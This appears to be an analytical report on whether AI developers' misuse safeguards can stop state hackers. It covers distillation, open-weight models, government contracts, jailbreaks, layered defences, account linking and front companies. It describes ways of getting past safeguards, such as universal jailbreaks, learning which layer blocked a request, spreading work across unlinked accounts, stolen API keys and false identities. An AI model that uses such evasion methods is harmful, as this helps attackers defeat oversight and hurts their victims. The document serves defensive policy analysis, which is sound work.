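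The cost would hardly have deterred the copiers. At an assumed ten cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $1.6 million, a small fraction of what it cost to train GPT-4. Copiers also need computing power to train and run the new model, which they can't get through the accounts they use to query the original. The Cipher Brief argues that distillation could let Chinese developers get around American limits on exports of advanced chips. Distillation can reduce the computing power they need for a given level of performance, but they still need chips.

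A copy also lacks much of what makes the original useful. It learns mainly from the tasks in the sample, so it may do well on common programming problems and badly on unusual ones. It doesn't get the original's weights or full private reasoning, and the developer can hide more. Anthropic has a smaller model shorten and paraphrase some of the text that Claude produces between steps of a task, so a copier sees only the paraphrase. Test models that Anthropic trained on transcripts protected by these paraphrases and by summaries of Claude's reasoning gained clearly less skill at programming and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic considers the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

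Refusals can leave gaps in a copy too, because if Claude won't write code for an attack on a power station, the copier has no answer to train on. But the copier can collect answers about ordinary programming, and a model may learn skills from them that also help in an attack. The copier can then train the copy without the original's refusals. For espionage, a somewhat weaker model that obeys every request may be more useful than a stronger one that often refuses.

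Stopping people from copying a model's abilities can make stealing its weights more attractive. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as identity checks and defences against distillation make other ways of obtaining those abilities more expensive. The budget model also predicts this kind of switch to theft.

The three companies that Anthropic accused of copying are commercial firms, and their copying would not prove that a state ordered it. The state may not need to order it, because all three have released models that anyone, including their own government, can download.

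### Downloading a model

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights for others to run. In late 2026 the best such models come from Chinese companies and trail the strongest American models by some months. The size of the gap depends on the task and the test. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's risk report thought in August that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, was already as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, but offered no test results to support this.

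The AI Security Institute's results from April to December 2026 show that AI models' hacking ability can improve greatly in a few months. If open models improve at the same pace, six months behind, anyone with suitable computers could run one that matches GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by mid-2027. Cheaper models are also improving quickly, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026).

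A state can download an open-weight model for free, without an account that a company could ban. Running the model takes chips, and removing its refusals may take further training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a study of what different attackers can afford, puts large-scale training of an open model for malicious purposes at $1 million to $10 million. That would stop most amateurs, but it is no more than the budget of one class 4 operation, and the state can use the trained model for as many operations as it likes.

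The main disadvantage for the state is therefore the delay. Developers want defenders to use that time to find and fix flaws before the same abilities become widely available. OpenAI calls it a "defender's window". More than 100 signatories made a similar argument in an open letter described in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Anthropic applied the idea in Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Mythos models to secure important software while the company withheld the models from general release.

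The value of the delay depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a new frontier model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, makers fix 100 a month, and an open model with the same ability appears after six months. If everyone installs each fix at once, 600 of the flaws are gone before the open model arrives. If everyone takes seven months, none are, because even the fixes released in the first month have not yet been installed.

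A delay before an open model is available also protects less against a state that can get a frontier model another way. An agency doesn't have to wait if it has stolen the latest weights or if its government is a customer of the company that made them.

### Governments as customers

Many government uses of AI are routine. OpenAI, for example, offered Californian state and local agencies a 50% discount on usage in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Military and intelligence agencies can be customers too. They don't have to deceive the developer, so their contracts and the law are the main limits on what they do.

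The clearest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in February 2026. The Pentagon already used Claude and wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Each piece of information about a person may be legal to buy and harmless by itself, but a model can assemble millions of them into detailed profiles of a whole population. He also considered current models too unreliable to control weapons on their own.

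The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a private company decide how the armed forces could operate. This objection also rests on a serious principle, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier's management. But a company can normally refuse to sell its product for certain purposes, and the customer can look elsewhere.

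Neither side gave way. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

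The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, Palantir's military targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly still ran on Claude. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

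Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in that one, according to The Next Web. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model has to rely on the customer to follow the contract.

A contract can also bind a state only as far as the state's own law protects the company that signed it. Chinese law requires companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a developer there has little basis for refusing. Nevo and colleagues note that weights are much harder to protect in countries where intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. American companies can sue their government, as Anthropic did, but court cases take time, and the government may be able to use a rival's model in the meantime.

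## What misuse safeguards can achieve against a state

Misuse safeguards don't hinder a state that runs a model on its own computers or has signed a contract with the developer. They matter when a hostile state uses a company's service while hiding its identity, as the groups that Anthropic and OpenAI caught did. The main safeguards are refusals, which the model learns in training; classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block harmful ones; account monitoring; and identity checks.

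A sceptic could argue that misuse safeguards are pointless against a state. A state can afford whatever expense a safeguard adds. If it makes enough attempts, one will eventually succeed, and if none does, it can get the same capability elsewhere. If all three claims are true, safeguards inconvenience ordinary users without stopping any government.

### What a state loses with its account

The sceptic is right that a new account costs very little, and some attackers use other people's. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took a company's API keys (passwords that let software use a model) from its suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A state could do the same, and after a ban it would only need to find another key.

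Detection costs an attacker more when it exposes the rest of the operation. Suppose an agency would have to spend $200 to replace its accounts, $10,000 to replace its servers and malware, and $100,000 to get back into each of the five networks it has broken into. The developer has a 50% chance of noticing the misuse. The table applies the cost-per-use formula to three possible responses.

| Developer's response | Agency's loss on discovery | Expected loss |
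|---|---|---|
| Bans the accounts | $200 | $100 |
| Also shares details of the servers and malware | $10,200 | $5,100 |
| Also warns the five victims | $510,200 | $255,100 |

In this example, nearly all of the deterrent comes from the warnings. Developers can sometimes give them early, because attackers use models to plan as well as to break in. Anthropic identified 20 or more organisations as targets of the Russian group GTG-20006 from the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as its live operations. A ministry that learns it is on such a list can change its passwords and look for intruders before it loses anything. A late warning helps much less, because nobody can take back stolen data, and this group had already stolen hundreds of gigabytes.

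The technical details, which security teams call "indicators of compromise", include server addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of files. Other organisations can use them to recognise the same attacker, and sharing them with rival developers makes it harder for a banned group to carry on with another company's model. But GTG-20006 had AI agents that rebuilt its malware when security products detected it. It could therefore change its file fingerprints more easily than its choice of targets, and sharing the fingerprints would have hindered it little.

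An agency can try to limit its losses by dividing the work among many accounts, so that none looks suspicious. Suppose it uses 20 accounts and the developer has a 5% chance of noticing each one. If the developer treats them separately, it finds one on average and the agency keeps the other 19. If the developer can link them, for example through a shared payment card, it has a 64% chance of noticing at least one and so finding them all. Each extra account then raises the agency's risk of losing every account. A careful agency would avoid sharing cards or servers between accounts, but this takes time and skilled staff.

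According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company assesses the cyber risk of whole campaigns because a user can combine harmless-looking steps across sessions, accounts and products. Businesses that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest. The identifier is optional, so a state agency could look for a business that doesn't supply it.

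Linking also requires records, which some customers don't want developers to keep. Banks and hospitals may have good reasons to object. According to the blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic said it had caught several attackers who were misusing customers' accounts only by comparing many requests over time. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a compromise in which Anthropic keeps no customer data but still monitors automatically for misuse. Having fewer records would presumably make it harder for investigators to reconstruct a campaign that lasted for months.

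The agencies with the most to lose may respond to monitoring by keeping their best tools and most sensitive targets away from any foreign company's model. That would be a success for the safeguards, because those operations would get no help from the model, but a count of banned accounts would not include it. A contractor paid for each inbox it breaks into has less to protect and would probably risk using one.

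### Ten thousand attempts against several layers

The sceptic's second claim is true in principle. An attack with any chance of success will eventually work if the attacker can repeat it for ever, but this can take an enormous number of attempts. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, calculated how this number grows when a defender adds layers. Lohn modelled computer networks, but the same mathematics applies to the layers around an AI model.

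Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past one layer, n the number of layers and N the number of attempts. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Suppose an attacker gets past each layer one time in ten and makes 10,000 attempts.

| Independent layers | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds |
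|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

With six layers, the attacker would need a million attempts to get back to a 63% chance of success, so two extra layers offset a hundredfold increase in attempts. Money is of limited help because every attempt has to go through an account. If the developer bans each account after 20 suspicious requests, 10,000 attempts require 500 accounts and a million require 50,000.

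This result depends heavily on the layers failing independently. If three of the six layers always fail together, they protect no better than one, so the developer effectively has four layers and the attacker's chance of success is 63% again. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a trick that defeats every layer at once, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is at least 63%, however many layers the developer adds.

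Layers of safeguards can easily share weaknesses. A developer may train the model and its classifiers on the same examples of harmful requests, so a request unlike any of those examples may get past them all. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make this less likely. A harder problem is that refusals and classifiers both judge the text of a request. A request to summarise a mailbox looks much the same whether the user owns the mailbox or stole it, so any layer that sees only the text will almost always let it through. Account monitoring and reports from victims provide different evidence, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

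Lohn's first model also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. In a second version, an attacker who has beaten a layer once can beat it every time. With p at one in ten, the attacker then fails an average of nine times per layer. That makes 36 failures for four layers instead of about 10,000, and 54 for six layers instead of about a million. The second version is probably closer to the truth, because people who try to defeat AI safeguards do learn. A developer can slow them down by hiding which layer blocked a request. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-6 Astra this information, which was more than ordinary users can see.

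A defender facing attackers who learn has to catch them before they finish. Lohn imagines 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences that each take an average of 20 attempts to break. The defender has a 5% chance of discovering each attempt, and after a discovery removes the attacker and repairs whatever has failed. Lohn puts the chance of even one break-in below 5%.

That figure is too low if luck plays a part, because the formula assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts. An attempt is as likely to break a defence as to give the attacker away, so an attacker has roughly even odds of getting past each defence unnoticed. The chance of getting past all 15 is about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and there is about a 99% chance that at least one would. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since seven more defences would bring that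 chance back below 5%.

This result depends on the repairs. If a developer bans an account but leaves the weakness in place, the attacker can open a new account and continue with everything it has learned.

### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past an AI model's safeguards. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works for a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI employs experts to look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix them, and the time the experts take to find one is a rough measure of how strong the safeguards are.

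The time experts need to break a model's safeguards has risen sharply for some kinds of request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as about ten minutes and seven hours. Davies, who leads the AISI team, still reported that the team had broken every system it tested. The strength of a model's safeguards had little to do with how capable the model was, which suggests that it depends mostly on how much work the developer puts in. That work was uneven across types of misuse, with biological misuse taking about five hours to unlock and some other harmful content taking ten minutes.

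In 2026 AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February AISI also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human labour may understate what a well-equipped attacker can do.

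Later models seem to have held up better. AISI, the US government, private companies and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, and Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak. Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra before September and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, although OpenAI's own automated searches found some, which it then worked to block. These results aren't directly comparable with the six or seven hours, because the testers had different tasks and access. Failing to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't rule out narrower ones.

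At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time would cost $1,400, which would deter almost no government. Even 5,000 hours would cost $1 million, a tenth of the budget for one operation by an attacker in RAND's fourth class. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated testing used about 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. But OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, while a state would have access to neither and would have to work through accounts that OpenAI can close.

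A jailbreak also resembles a zero-day exploit because the attacker pays for it once and can use it until somebody fixes the weakness. If a $1 million jailbreak lasts 100 uses, each use costs $10,000. If monitoring exposes it after five uses, each costs $200,000. A developer that runs its own model can change the safeguards for everyone at once, whereas a software maker has to wait for customers to install a patch, and some take months.

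Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a repair. By 12 June, three days after the model's release, Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic adds that ordinary software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, so fast deployment doesn't guarantee a complete fix. A jailbreak that a state keeps secret and uses sparingly may also go unnoticed for much longer than one that researchers report.

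### What a few months' lead is worth

Blocking a request achieves little if another model will answer it. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. On this evidence, the sceptic's third claim is right about the Amazon case.

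The argument that a state can switch to another model is less convincing when the best model can do something the others can't. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but the public can't use it that way. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a hacking request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work. A state that can't get past Fable 5's safeguards still gets help, but from the older model.

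Withholding a capability becomes less useful as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating.

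A safeguard that only delays a state can still be worth having if defenders use the time. Restricted releases such as Project Glasswing were meant to let them do so. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

OpenAI took a similar approach. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI first offered advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

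It is hard to say how much these releases achieved. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives no count of the flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed. OpenAI reported that Astra had found two zero-days in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and that it was disclosing them to the maintainers. Patching reached a record rate from June to September, without a comparable rise in attacks. This is consistent with a useful head start, but makers may have found many of the flaws with publicly available models. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November used only old weaknesses, so a head start in finding new ones would not have prevented them.

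A state agency driven off a company's service may move to an open model on its own computers. It may get less help there, but nobody outside the agency will see its list of targets. OpenAI has options short of a ban, such as adding monitoring or making the model refuse a wider range of requests. Letting a suspected spy continue under observation could reveal more victims to warn, but the spy may do further damage.

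### Whether developers plan for states

A developer's threat model describes who might misuse a model and how, and it influences which safeguards the developer builds and tests. Many threat models leave out states. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, covers misuse by non-state actors. It examines five practices: filtering dangerous material out of training data, further training to make models safer, monitoring, access control, and testing before release.

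Anthropic's threat model for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, according to *CB Threat Models*. According to a blogger's summary of the company's risk report, Anthropic had no formal threat model for hacking as of August 2026, even though hacking influenced many of the decisions in that report. Anthropic does have detailed rules for hacking requests. For example, Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop anyone from using it to write or spread malware, while still letting defenders take malware apart to see how it works.

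OpenAI's plans are broader. For biological and chemical weapons, it considers state programmes alongside lone individuals, non-state groups and insiders. For hacking, it assesses both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and its worst cases include sabotage of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar attack on the financial system. It also plans for attackers who take over a trusted user's account. Naming states in a threat model gives testers a standard to apply, though it doesn't prove that the safeguards work against them.

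AI developers have good reasons to concentrate on non-state attackers. A government that wants biological weapons can hire scientists and build laboratories, so a model may add less to its programme than to an amateur's. Fear of retaliation may restrain a government but not someone who expects to die in the attack. Safeguards strict enough to stop an intelligence service would also block much legitimate work, and Anthropic says many users already complain that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad.

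These reasons are weaker for hacking than for biological weapons. Espionage is routine work that depends on scarce skilled operators, and in the known cases state-linked groups have used models to replace them. Many state-sponsored attackers are also much less skilled than the best hackers. A safeguard that stops a capable criminal may also stop a contractor like i-Soon, but a developer won't know unless it considers contractors.

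A threat model built around amateurs can also lead a developer to measure the wrong thing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people build them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A state programme that already has experts might benefit greatly from a model that makes them faster without replacing them. In an assessment separate from its hacking tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

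A refusal may stop an amateur who doesn't know what to try next, but a state will keep trying. For a developer planning for states, it therefore makes more sense to invest in linking accounts run by the same attacker, warning victims and checking who its most trusted customers are.

### False names and front companies

Under tiered access, a developer gives its most dangerous capabilities only to people it trusts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic expects to keep blocking Fable 5's users from some everyday security work, such as writing exploits, until it has better ways to restrict access to "known good actors".

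The difference between access tiers can be large. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit under its standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A state therefore has a strong reason to pose as a defender. Even Daybreak Blue access would have limits, since Astra with that access fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of how much advanced hacking work it would do.

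States are unusually good at creating false identities. A government can issue genuine passports in invented names and set up a company abroad with an office, a website and a few real clients. It may also be able to use a real company, such as the security firm i-Soon. Anyone who checked i-Soon's registration would have found nothing false.

Checking nationality doesn't solve the problem either, because even a perfect check would admit an American recruited by a foreign agency. On 12 June 2026, after learning of Amazon's findings, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

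Identity checks limit how many accounts an attacker can run. The campaign to copy Claude that Anthropic blamed on three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each had needed a false identity costing $1,000, the identities would have cost $24 million. An espionage team that needs ten accounts would pay $10,000. The same check could discourage mass copying while barely affecting a small operation against one ministry.

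A false identity that can pass a serious check also takes longer to replace than an ordinary account. Suppose a front company costs $200,000 and takes a year to establish. A large agency can easily afford the money, but a year's delay still matters. The agency may also use the same front for several operations, so investigators who connect it to one may find the others. Identity checks are therefore most effective against a state when the developer keeps monitoring customers after approving them.

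It may be easier to steal access from a trusted customer than to become one. In April 2026, contractors who labelled data for outside companies got hold of an API key through a flaw in a platform for collecting data. For about two weeks they could use Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview among them. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The incident didn't involve a state, but a foreign agency could have recruited one of the contractors or exploited the same flaw.

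Trusted access is only as secure as the least secure organisation that has it. For almost a year, about 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's data suppliers used Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology. Only the suppliers had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

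OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on stronger account security and says that trusted users remain subject to monitoring. It is also restricting access by high-risk organisations and from high-risk jurisdictions. A front company in a friendly country could avoid the location restriction, but it would still be one of a relatively small number of customers with advanced access. Investigators can ask each approved security company whose software it is testing and call the client to check, which they couldn't do for hundreds of millions of ordinary users.
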